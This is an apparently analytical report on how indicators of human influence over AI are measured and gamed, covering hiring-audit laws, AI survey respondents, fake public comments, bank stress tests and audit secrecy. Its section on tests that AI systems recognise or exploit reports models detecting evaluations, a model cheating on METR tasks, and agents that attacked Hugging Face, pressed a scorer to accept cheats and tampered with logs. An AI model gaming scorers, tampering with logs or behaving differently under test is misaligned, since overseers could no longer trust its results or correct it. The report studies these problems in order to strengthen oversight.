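New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or recommends job candidates. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that an employer may use such a tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year and the employer publishes information about the results and notifies candidates. The audits test for unequal treatment and do not measure human influence, but they show what companies do when they must disclose something about automated decisions.

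The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer's software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40 = 0.75. The law does not require a minimum ratio, so it allows employers to keep using a tool with a low one. It also gives auditors much discretion over what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

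For tools that give candidates a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed on either side of the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, giving an impact ratio of 1, which indicates no disparity. If the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, no woman gets an interview. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, which sells AI auditing services, but anyone can check this objection with arithmetic.

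Few employers published disclosures. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for disclosures as a job seeker might. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other employers may not have broken the law, since some probably used no such software and others could decide that the law did not cover theirs. The city's rules apply only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human conclusion. An employer can avoid the audit by claiming that a recruiter considers the score alongside other factors, and outsiders have no way to check how much weight the recruiter gives it. A law meant to make automated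 decisions visible therefore gives employers another reason to exaggerate human influence.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years. This is unsurprising, because rejected candidates can't complain about scoring software if they never learn it was used.

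### Audits that companies have promised

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, so no one will be able to compare the audits with what companies do for some time. New York's experience suggests that the rules on who must have an audit deserve as much attention as the audits, because the public can learn very little from a missing report when companies can decide for themselves that they fall outside the law.

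On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" AI development. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

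An external auditor could test whether a company's reviewers catch planted faults, or merely confirm that the company has a review policy. DWS had an ESG policy that some of its senior managers had never heard of. The accord's auditors will also need protection if they report problems, because a company that dislikes their findings can leave the accord without a legal penalty.

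## How AI systems change the indicators themselves

An AI system can affect the indicators that people use to judge their influence over it, whereas a forest has no effect on how an auditor estimates its carbon. The system can supply the data, influence the people who answer the questions, or help to write and score the assessment. It can do all of this without intending to move the indicator, just by following instructions or doing its ordinary work.

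### AI respondents in surveys

A survey could measure human influence by asking workers whether they can overrule the AI systems they use, but the results mean little if AI answers the survey. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether an AI system could pass as a human respondent. He built a program that uses OpenAI's o4-mini model to complete online surveys without human help. In each run, the program played an invented person with a given age, education, income and home state, and kept a record of its answers so that later ones would be consistent with earlier ones.

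Researchers screen out bots and careless people with attention checks, questions that any attentive person should get right. Westwood gave the program 20 of these checks 300 times each, and it passed all but 10 of the 6,000 trials (99.8%). It never claimed to have done anything impossible, such as visiting the moon. It declined 97.7% of the tasks he set that are easy for AI but hard for most people.

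When Westwood then told the program to favour the Republicans, the Republican share of its answers to a question about the 2028 presidential election rose from 38% to 97%. The share fell to 1% when he told it to favour the Democrats. The party membership it reported hardly changed in either case. He calculated that between 10 and 52 such responses could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents.

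These numbers are small because the race was close. A two-point lead among 1,600 people is 32 people, so 33 false responses reverse it. Those 33 responses can't move any percentage in the survey by more than about two points. An indicator is therefore most exposed to false responses when something depends on whether it crosses a threshold, as with a rule that takes effect when fewer than half of workers say they can overrule AI.

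In the polling experiment, the program only followed Westwood's instructions. But it could usually infer an experiment's purpose, and Westwood warns that such a respondent may produce data that confirm the researcher's hypothesis without being told to. For example, a researcher who expects training to make officials feel more in control could get that result from programs posing as officials.

PNAS, which published the study, awarded it a prize, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that the study proved less than Westwood claimed, because completing one survey is much easier than keeping up an account on a platform that verifies identities and compares each person's behaviour across many surveys. PNAS rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits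 survey participants, and another used to advise it. Their point about accounts is still sound, and Westwood notes that an attacker would need accounts and would have to be among the people a panel samples.

### How common AI respondents are

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first tried their detection tests on 211 people who took a survey in person. Only 2.4% of them failed at least one of the five most effective tests. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% at Prolific, not significantly different from the in-person rate, to 41% at Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some failures may have come from people who pasted text or looked up answers.

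The contamination changed the survey's findings about AI. Respondents who failed the tests rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical, averaging 2.47 against 1.04 for those who passed. This made Mechanical Turk respondents seem much more tolerant of AI than the people who answered in person, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Zhang and colleagues removed the suspect responses.

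AI-generated responses could distort a survey about human influence. If 40% of the people surveyed say they can overrule AI, but 20% of all responses come from AI systems that always answer yes, the survey will report 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 100% = 52%.

One AI agent escaped detection every time because its designer knew the tests in advance. It took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody could make money this way, but someone trying to change a poll result wouldn't need to. At $6.23 each, 52 responses would cost about $324, plus the cost of obtaining the accounts.

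A preprint funded by Prolific gives lower estimates. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the preprint flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outsiders cannot check the result because Prolific has not released its detection tool. The two studies used different tests, so their rates are not directly comparable, but both found that Mechanical Turk was by far the worst.

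Surveys that anyone can join through a link may be more exposed than any of these platforms. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that had 32 responses after three weeks and 2,334 by the fourth. The researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them. Verified people can also use a chatbot to answer questions. In a pilot study in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, although this does not prove that they used AI.

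People who answer carelessly to collect a reward are an older problem than AI-written answers, and may still be a larger one. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a November 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 people, 18% of whom gave at least one answer that was almost certainly false, such as having visited the International Space Station. Only 1% of the written answers were probably written by AI, though subtler ones may have gone unnoticed.

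Bogus respondents tend to say yes to everything. Their answers to "Can you overrule the AI?" would therefore overstate human influence, while their answers to "Does AI make your decisions?" would understate it. Pew tried to remove such respondents by matching names and addresses to voter records, but this also removed many honest people who had declined to identify themselves. As a result, the share of respondents who answered yes to at least 10 of 15 questions rose from 7% to 12%.

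Mercer says that polls that recruit people offline by random sampling are generally immune to bogus respondents. *Public opinion trends in American society* calls concerns about AI respondents in face-to-face surveys "virtually nonexistent".

### Public comments under other people's names

An agency could also count how many people take part in its decisions. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021, Associated Press). About 8.5 million came from a campaign funded by broadband companies, and one college student in California apparently submitted another 7.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

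There were fake comments on both sides. The broadband companies paid contractors more than $4 million to collect support, but the Attorney General found no evidence that they had direct knowledge of the fraud, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). The case predates today's language models, so it shows only how easily a comment count can fail.

A more recent California case did involve AI. In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area was considering rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. It received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5, and a spokesperson called the number of comments unusually high, Canary Media reported.

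When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders of 20,000 comments, several said they had not written or authorised the messages, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club is an environmental group that campaigns on such issues, and a few denials don't show how many of the comments were false or whether they changed any votes. If they did change votes, the influence belonged to whoever commissioned the campaign, but a participation count would record it as the influence of 20,000 residents.

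AI help does not make a comment fake. A resident who struggles to write formal English may use AI to say exactly what she means, which would increase her influence. *Who's in Charge?* gives the opposite example, in which someone who cares about a forest but has little time asks an AI assistant to draft a public comment. If the draft misstates that person's position and they send it anyway, they have consented to a comment that does not express their view. A regulator who contacted them would confirm that they sent the comment and count it as genuine.

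### Changing the people who are measured

An AI system can also change people's behaviour, and an accurate measurement then records the change as if it were their own preference. This can happen through performative prediction, the term Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 for predictions that influence the outcomes they predict.

Suppose the benefits agency uses an AI system to forecast what share of claimants will ask for an official to review their award, and hires reviewers accordingly. If it hires fewer, queues grow and some claimants give up. Let the share who ask be:

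share who ask = 4% + 0.6 × forecast

If the system forecasts 20%, then 16% ask. If it learns from this and forecasts 16% the next year, 13.6% ask. After several more years, the forecast and the outcome both settle at 10%, because 4% + 0.6 × 10% = 10%. The forecast is now perfectly accurate, and a minister could conclude that only 10% of claimants want a human review. But 16% would have asked if the agency had hired enough reviewers for 20%. The system caused this without intent, just by predicting accurately.

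Auto-induced distributional shift, a term from a 2020 paper by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, is a change that a learning system causes in its own future inputs. For example, a music service that recommends one style may end up with listeners who like that style. Krueger and colleagues worried that some training methods would reward a system for causing such a change, even if its designers wanted it only to adapt to users as they were.

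For example, the benefits agency might compare two AI systems by how often officials approve their summaries. System A stays at 90%. System B starts at 85%, but its confident style gradually makes officials less critical, and after six months they approve 96%. The agency would keep A if it chose after a week, but after six months it would keep B, the system that changed its officials, even if B was not aiming to change them.

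### When people approve of losing influence

*Who's in Charge?* offers some evidence that users can approve of conversations that may reduce their control. The researchers searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or hand their personal decisions to Claude. In some of these, users asked for word-for-word scripts for romantic messages and apparently sent them as written.

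Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. In separate data from users who had submitted feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-up ratings more often than the baseline.

A developer who trained an assistant on these ratings could therefore make such conversations more common. But the study mostly measured the potential for harm, and the higher ratings may reflect a real wish to defer to AI on some matters. A few users later expressed regret, saying, for example, "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. Most people who regretted a decision would probably not return to the chat to say so, and people who never noticed the influence could not report it.

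Persuasion can have the same effect on self-reports. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. In one, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. AI moved their views 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In another, AI raised donations to a charity by 21.3% of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6% for professional canvassers.

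The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. When the experimenters limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were poor at noticing false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied.

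Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers who chatted for a median of 14 minutes, which few campaigns could arrange. The experimenters had instructed the AI to persuade, so the results show how well the AI can persuade when asked. People who talk to an assistant every day may experience a larger or more lasting effect, but the experiments did not test this.

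Suppose an official works for months with an assistant that favours strict decisions, and she comes to favour them too. If a survey asks whether she decides for herself, she can truthfully say yes. She also has full influence under the counterfactual definition, which does not depend on where her judgement came from. The assistant may have given her good reasons, in which case she is better informed and has lost nothing.

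An agency that uses an AI assistant to review claims could measure how the assistant changes decisions without relying on officials' own accounts. It could randomly assign half of its officials to work without the assistant for several months, then give both groups the same files. If officials with the assistant reject 30% of claims and the others reject 22%, the assistant has raised the rejection rate by 8 percentage points, even if every official reports being in control. Someone would still have to examine the files to judge whether the stricter decisions were better.

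### AI as author and rater

An auditor can easily spot an overloaded official who pastes the same written reason into every file. But if the AI system that recommended the awards also drafts the reasons, each one can be different and mention details from the right file, whether or not the official has read the file. A specific reason is then much weaker evidence of a careful review. Like the system's summaries, the reasons it drafts will tend to leave out whatever it overlooked.

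An AI rater can have the same weakness. Suppose it checks 1,000 faulty recommendations from another system and catches 80% of those with faults it can recognise. If it can recognise all the faults, it misses 200 recommendations. If it can't recognise the faults in 700 because it shares the other system's blind spots, it catches 240 of the remaining 300 and misses 760 in total.

This is a concern for Anthropic's self-rated automation index and for *Who's in Charge?*, in which one Claude model rated people's conversations with Claude models. When the paper compared the model's ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". That is a lenient standard, since a rater that called every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". On the other hand, several of the paper's authors work for Anthropic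 and published findings unflattering to the company's product.

### Tests that AI systems recognise or exploit

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often an AI system obeys when an official tells it to stop. It obeys 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 90% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of the auditor's tests, the measured rate will be 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 90 = 97.2%, although the rate in ordinary use is 90%.

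AI systems can often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may do better. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it. If it does, the reason may be that it learned during training that certain responses earn rewards in situations that look like tests, rather than that it plans to deceive.

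A model can also make its own test results impossible to interpret by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an attempt to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

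| How METR could score the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

R&D World reported that METR regarded none of these figures as robust. The confidence interval for the middle estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that excluding the attempts meant discarding data from some of the most informative tasks.

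Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the cheating attempts are excluded and 80% if they count as successes. Only the first rate is below the 50% threshold, so the scoring rule determines whether the model's time horizon extends to tasks of this length.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later examined the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents spent days trying to get the test's scorer to accept cheats and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into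 the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. It also reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained spoofed material.

These agents come closest to acting with intent, because they made a long effort to target the measurement itself. The logs also matter for measuring human influence, because comparing saved recommendations with final awards works only if the AI system cannot alter the saved recommendations.

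### Whether narrow cases matter for societal indicators

Most of these cases are narrow or come from tests. Westwood built his survey program as a demonstration, Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI systems to persuade, and METR was measuring performance on software tasks. The attack on Hugging Face harmed a real company, but the agents were pursuing a test score. None of these cases shows an AI system deliberately steering a societal indicator, such as a national opinion poll or labour's share of GDP.

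A model that exploits a scorer in a test can usually reach the scorer and may have received rewards for passing similar tests. Few AI systems have comparable access to national statistics or any reward that depends on them, which is a good reason not to treat the test results as forecasts. For the same reason, the lack of deliberate gaming so far is weak evidence of what a system would do if someone made such an indicator its objective.

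The reply is much weaker against distortions that need no intent. The California regulator received its comments before a real vote, and researchers use the survey platforms that Zhang and colleagues tested. For those indicators, the size of the error matters more than whether the motive belongs to an AI system, a consultant or someone collecting survey fees. On current evidence, AI responses could reverse a close result in an online survey or overwhelm a count of public comments, but they would be unlikely to hide a large fall in human influence from a face-to-face survey of randomly chosen people. Such a survey would still miss any loss of influence that respondents had not noticed.

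## Publishing or withholding the exact indicators

Volkswagen could cheat on the American emissions test because the test was predictable. A benefits agency that knows which faults an auditor will plant has a similar advantage. The auditor can remove that advantage by keeping the exact indicators secret, but secrecy also has drawbacks.

Publishing an indicator lets people find mistakes in it. Filippi and colleagues could show what New York's impact ratio leaves out only because they knew how auditors calculate it. Institutions can also learn from a published indicator what they are expected to do. The agency is unlikely to train officials to compare medical letters with the AI system's summary if nobody tells it that this matters. Finally, publishing limits the measurer's discretion. The team behind the World Bank's Doing Business ranking had more room to adjust individual countries' scores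 because some of the ranking's rules were unwritten.

The case for secrecy is that publishing a measure also reveals what an institution can safely neglect. If the agency knows that the auditor plants only missing signatures, it can train officials to look for those, and they may catch every planted fault but overlook every misread medical report. If it does not know which faults will be planted, its safest option is to train officials to catch all kinds. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) recounts that Jeremy Bentham made this argument about civil service examinations in 1830, since candidates who cannot predict which part of the syllabus will come up have to study all of it.

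### Surprise audits and announced ones

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, argues that neither publishing nor withholding the exact indicators is always better. He compares an examination to a speed trap. If drivers know where the police are, they slow down only there. If they do not know, they may slow down everywhere or not at all, depending on the fine and the number of patrols.

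Suppose the benefits agency has ten duties that each cost 3 to perform. An auditor can check two of them a year and fines the agency for each neglected duty she finds. If she draws the two at random and keeps the draw secret, each duty has a 2 in 10 chance of an audit. With a fine of 20, neglecting a duty costs 0.2 × 20 = 4 in expectation, which is more than the 3 the agency would save, so it performs all ten duties. With a fine of 10, neglect costs only 2 in expectation, and the agency performs none.

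If the auditor announces in advance which two of the ten duties it will check, the agency compares the cost of performing each one with the full fine. It then performs those two and neglects the other eight.

| Fine | Duties performed if the draw is secret | Duties performed if the auditor announces the draw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 |

In this example, secrecy works only if the fine exceeds 15, while an announcement works if the fine exceeds 3. Extra audits can make up for a low fine. If the auditor could check four duties instead of two, a fine of 10 would mean an expected fine of 4 for each neglected duty, and a secret draw would get all ten duties done.

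The better policy also depends on the agency. If an understaffed agency must spend 5 to perform each duty, a secret draw with a fine of 20 gets no duties done, but an announcement still gets two done. Lazear similarly concludes that announcing the exact requirements suits students who find learning difficult. An auditor who must treat all agencies alike would get more duties done through secrecy as long as more than a fifth of the agencies were well staffed, but claimants at the understaffed ones would get nothing from it.

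The example assumes that every duty is equally valuable and that the agency cares only about average costs. Even so, it gives a reason to doubt secret audits where failure has few consequences. The White House accord on AI, for instance, carries no legal penalty. Unless bad publicity hurts the companies badly, a short published list of checks might achieve more than a long secret one.

An auditor with a low fine can also draw two duties at random each year and announce them. The agency still performs only two a year, but no duty stays neglected forever. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) finds that occasional periods of unusually heavy policing can likewise be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime.

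### Hidden weights

Ederer and colleagues study a worker who divides her effort between two tasks and knows which one she finds easier, while her employer does not. If the employer publishes how much each task pays, she can put too much effort into the easier one. Hiding the pay rates can make her divide her effort more evenly, provided she dislikes risk.

Suppose an official has 40 hours to check medical evidence and income records. The agency will pay a bonus of £10 an hour for one task and £2 for the other, and will toss a coin afterwards to decide which task earns more. If she spends all 40 hours on income records, she earns either £400 or £80, an average of £240. If she spends 20 hours on each, she earns £240 for certain. An official who dislikes risk will prefer the even split, while one who cares only about the average will do whichever task she finds easier.

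If one task is much easier for her, she may still lean towards it and accept some risk, and the agency will have to pay her more for that risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that a published scheme is better if the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if she minds risk too little, or if the employer has little need for both tasks. Hidden weights are better, for example, if she only slightly prefers one task. These results cover only schemes in which pay rises in proportion to measured performance.

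Human oversight probably needs both tasks, since an official who checks only income records will miss the misread medical reports. Attitudes to risk are a bigger obstacle. An individual official may fear losing her bonus, but a company that runs hundreds of offices can expect good and bad luck to average out, so hidden weights would influence it less.

Ederer and colleagues also describe how American law schools gamed the published formula behind the *U.S. News* ranking. Some admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, and others created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures. These cases are evidence that people exploit published weights, but they do not show that secret weights would have stopped them.

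### How a secret rule can hurt the regulator

Institutions that do not know a rule will try to guess it. In 2016 Moritz Hardt and colleagues modelled strategic classification, in which applicants know the rule used to judge them and can spend effort or money to change their features. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) extends the model to applicants who must infer a secret rule from other people's results.

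Suppose a regulator wants to license offices whose oversight deserves at least 60 points out of 100. Any office can add up to 10 points through cosmetic changes, and will make them if it expects to win a licence that way. If the regulator publishes a pass mark of 60, offices that deserve only 50 can pass. If she allows for the cosmetic changes and publishes a pass mark of 70, only offices that deserve at least 60 can reach it. She then licenses the right offices, although those that deserve less than 70 have to waste money on cosmetic changes to pass.

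Now suppose she keeps the pass mark of 70 secret and the offices guess that it is 65. An office that deserves 62 raises its score to 65 and fails. An office that deserves 67 thinks it is safe, changes nothing and also fails. If deserved scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the offices wrongly expect scores from 65 to 70 to pass, which is 5% of the range, but the regulator wrongly refuses 10% of offices. Guessing too high also causes errors. If the offices guess 75, those that deserve between 60 and 65 cannot reach it, so they do not try.

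Ghalme and colleagues call the increase in the error rate from secrecy the "price of opacity". It is 10 percentage points when the regulator has allowed for gaming and the offices guess 65. It can be negative when she has not allowed for gaming. Suppose she set the pass mark at 60. Publishing it would let in the 10% of offices between 50 and 60. If she kept it secret and the offices guessed 55, none of these would raise their scores enough to pass, and she would make no errors.

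In experiments with invented data and a large set of loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that hiding the decision rule could make decisions considerably less accurate. Applicants with few social connections suffered most. Small agencies that know few others, or cannot afford consultants, might be at a similar disadvantage. A regulator who could predict agencies' guesses about the rule could correct for them, but hiding the rule makes those guesses hard to predict.

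Secret indicators can also leak. Volunteers in Germany collected people's credit data to reconstruct the secret scoring algorithm of the credit agency SCHUFA. Hardt and colleagues warned that secrecy is "not a robust solution" for this reason.

### The dispute over bank stress tests

The Federal Reserve (Fed), the US central bank, has been divided over this choice since its board announced changes to its stress tests in December 2024. The dispute concerns banks, so it bears on human influence only by analogy. Each year the Fed estimates how much capital large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. Since 2020 this estimate has helped determine how much capital each bank must hold, so banks benefit when the estimated loss is smaller.

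The Fed used to publish its stress test scenarios and some information about its models, but not the full models. Banks and business groups announced a legal challenge to the tests on 24 December 2024, according to a document from the Senate Banking Committee. In October 2025 the Fed's board voted 6 to 1 to propose full publication, and it released the equations, variables and coefficients with the proposal, as American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* reported.

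The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) argues that banks could plan better if they knew how much capital each line of business would require, and that this could help them lend more. Supporters also argue that due process should allow a bank to challenge a model that determines how much capital it must hold, and that outside experts may find errors the Fed's staff missed.

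Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the proposal, expects banks to exploit the errors instead. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he predicts that they will move into assets whose risks the models underestimate and temporarily rearrange their balance sheets before the test. Suppose the Fed's model and a bank both predict that one type of loan will lose 5% in a recession, but for a second type the model predicts 4% and the bank predicts 7%. Without breaking a rule or falsifying a record, the bank could move $10 billion from the first type to the second, which would lower its losses in the test by $100 million but raise the losses it expects by $200 million.

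Publication would also let an outsider point out that 4% is too low. Barr replies that banks will object to estimates that are too high and keep quiet about those that are too low, so each round of comments tends to weaken the test. Academics have no such motive, but they have less to gain from spending months on the models. Researchers could check Barr's prediction by counting how many changes after public comments raise projected losses and how many lower them.

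Barr also fears that banks will neglect their own risk models, copy the Fed's and crowd into the same assets. He notes that the proposal acknowledges gaming will increase but does not estimate by how much. He adds that the Fed cannot take the details back if publication turns out to be a mistake.

In February 2026 the Fed kept existing capital requirements in place until 2027 so it could consider public comments, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected that this froze the requirements at outdated levels. Another governor, Lisa Cook, acknowledged that seeing the scenarios early could lead banks to adjust their balance sheets, but she thought the freeze reduced that risk for the year, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that all 32 banks stayed above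 their minimum requirements in the June 2026 test. This result is weak evidence on whether publication leads to gaming, because it did not affect the banks' capital requirements.

The board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by 6 votes to 1, as Kyle Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and any major model changes. From 2028 it will average each bank's two latest results. It expects this and the other changes to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing the total, according to the Brazilian news report *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* (TNOnline). Barr dissented again, saying the rules would significantly weaken the test.

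Averaging does not remove the reward for a temporary improvement. A bank that hides a loss of one percentage point in one year's test would lower its requirement by half a point in each of two years, instead of by one point in a single year. The Fed will also test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks and count the worse result. This may help more, because a temporary hedge against one shock will no longer be enough.

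The 2027 test should provide the first real evidence about gaming. If banks reduce their risks shortly before the Fed records their balance sheets and increase them afterwards, Barr's fear will look justified.

### Tax returns and AI benchmarks

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scores tax returns to help decide which to audit, and it keeps the formulas secret. Taxpayers can still find out what they owe, because the tax law is public. The secrecy covers only how the IRS looks for mistakes, so it withholds much less from taxpayers than a secret tax law would. The IRS also audits some returns at random, which can reveal kinds of evasion that its formulas miss.

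Developers of AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) often keep some questions secret, because a model that saw the questions and answers during training may score well just by remembering them. Publishing half of the questions can be more informative than hiding them all. If a model answers 90% of the published questions correctly but only 60% of equally difficult hidden ones, the gap suggests that it has memorised some answers. An auditor at the benefits agency could similarly plant both published and secret types of fault, and compare the detection rates to estimate how far officials had merely prepared for the test.

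Held-out questions are hard to keep secret from the companies whose models they test. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the questions there. A company that funds a benchmark can also get access to its questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI, the research institute that created it, therefore needed a separate set that OpenAI had not seen.

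### Partial disclosure

An auditor can publish what she is trying to measure and keep the test items secret. For example, she could announce that officials must catch misread medical reports and wrong income figures, without revealing which files she will plant. The agency can then train its staff, and the public can object if the list leaves out something important. But outsiders can't check whether a planted file is fair.

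Drawing the items from a published pool solves that problem but makes it possible for an AI assistant to detect them. If the auditor publishes 1,000 test files and plants 50 of them, officials are unlikely to memorise all 1,000, but an assistant could compare every incoming file with the pool and flag the matches. The auditor would do better to publish a list of fault types and create new files from it. If the list covers every type that matters, officials who prepare for the test will learn much the same skills as they need for the job.

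An auditor could also choose the measure after the year has ended, a strategy that Manheim lists alongside secrecy and randomization. The agency she audits would not know in advance whether she would judge it by its detection rate or by how quickly it corrected mistakes. But an auditor who has already seen the results can choose whichever measure favours her friends. World Bank staff did something similar when they searched for doubtful scores to raise for China. Choosing the measure by public lottery would leave the agency just as uncertain without giving the auditor this power.

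Publishing the planted files a year later would let outsiders check the test without helping the agency pass it, although the auditor would have to write new files each year. Delay works less well for formulas. Planted files are easy to replace, but a formula published a year late still helps anyone who wants to game it, unless it has changed in the meantime.

An independent body could hold the secret, so that neither the agency nor its funding ministry could leak or misuse it. Somebody would still have to check that body's work. A parliamentary committee or a court could appoint experts to inspect the test in confidence.

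For seeded tests, the most promising combination is to publish the list of fault types, use new secret files, and publish those files after a delay. This preserves most public scrutiny and hides only what the agency could use to pass without doing the work.

### Secrecy and citizens' influence

Citizens have little influence over a measure they cannot see. If voters do not know how the government decides that officials are in control of an AI system, they cannot ask for a stricter standard. They lose little if the list of files the auditor planted is secret, but much more if the pass mark or the definition of effective oversight is secret.

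Secrecy can also hide unfairness from the people it affects. In 2023 Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at about three to five times the rate of other taxpayers. Taxpayers could not have discovered this from their own audits, and the researchers needed confidential tax records. Publishing the formulas might not have revealed it either, because the IRS does not record taxpayers' race. Giving researchers access to the results may therefore matter more than publishing the formulas.

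Manheim warns that a lack of transparency can reduce trust and that the law sometimes requires openness. An agency that loses funding because of a secret test will want to see the evidence. The regulator could show it the files it failed on and then stop using them. If 50 agencies each appealed over 20 different files, the regulator would have to replace 1,000, so a fair appeals process needs a budget for new test files.

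The regulator might save money by having an AI system write the secret files and score the officials' answers. But then perhaps nobody would know what the test was measuring, and people would have lost influence over the indicator meant to protect their influence. She could avoid this by having people write some of the files and rescore a random sample of the answers.

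## Designing an indicator set that is hard to game

Even if an auditor keeps her test files secret, testing only whether officials catch misread medical reports lets the benefits agency neglect everything else, such as correcting the mistakes they find. She can reduce this risk by choosing several indicators that the agency cannot easily raise together without giving its officials more influence. In the 2023 version of *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim describes how to build such a set, using examples from education, medicine and business. The paper reports no experiment, so the history of real targets is a better guide to what happens in practice. The targets for England's National Health Service (NHS) are among the best documented, though they relate to human influence only by analogy.

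### Real improvement and gaming in the English health service

From 2001 the government gave English hospital organisations, called trusts, a public rating of zero to three stars. Ambulance trusts joined the scheme in 2002. The ratings depended heavily on a few key targets, and the chief executive of a zero-star trust could lose their job.

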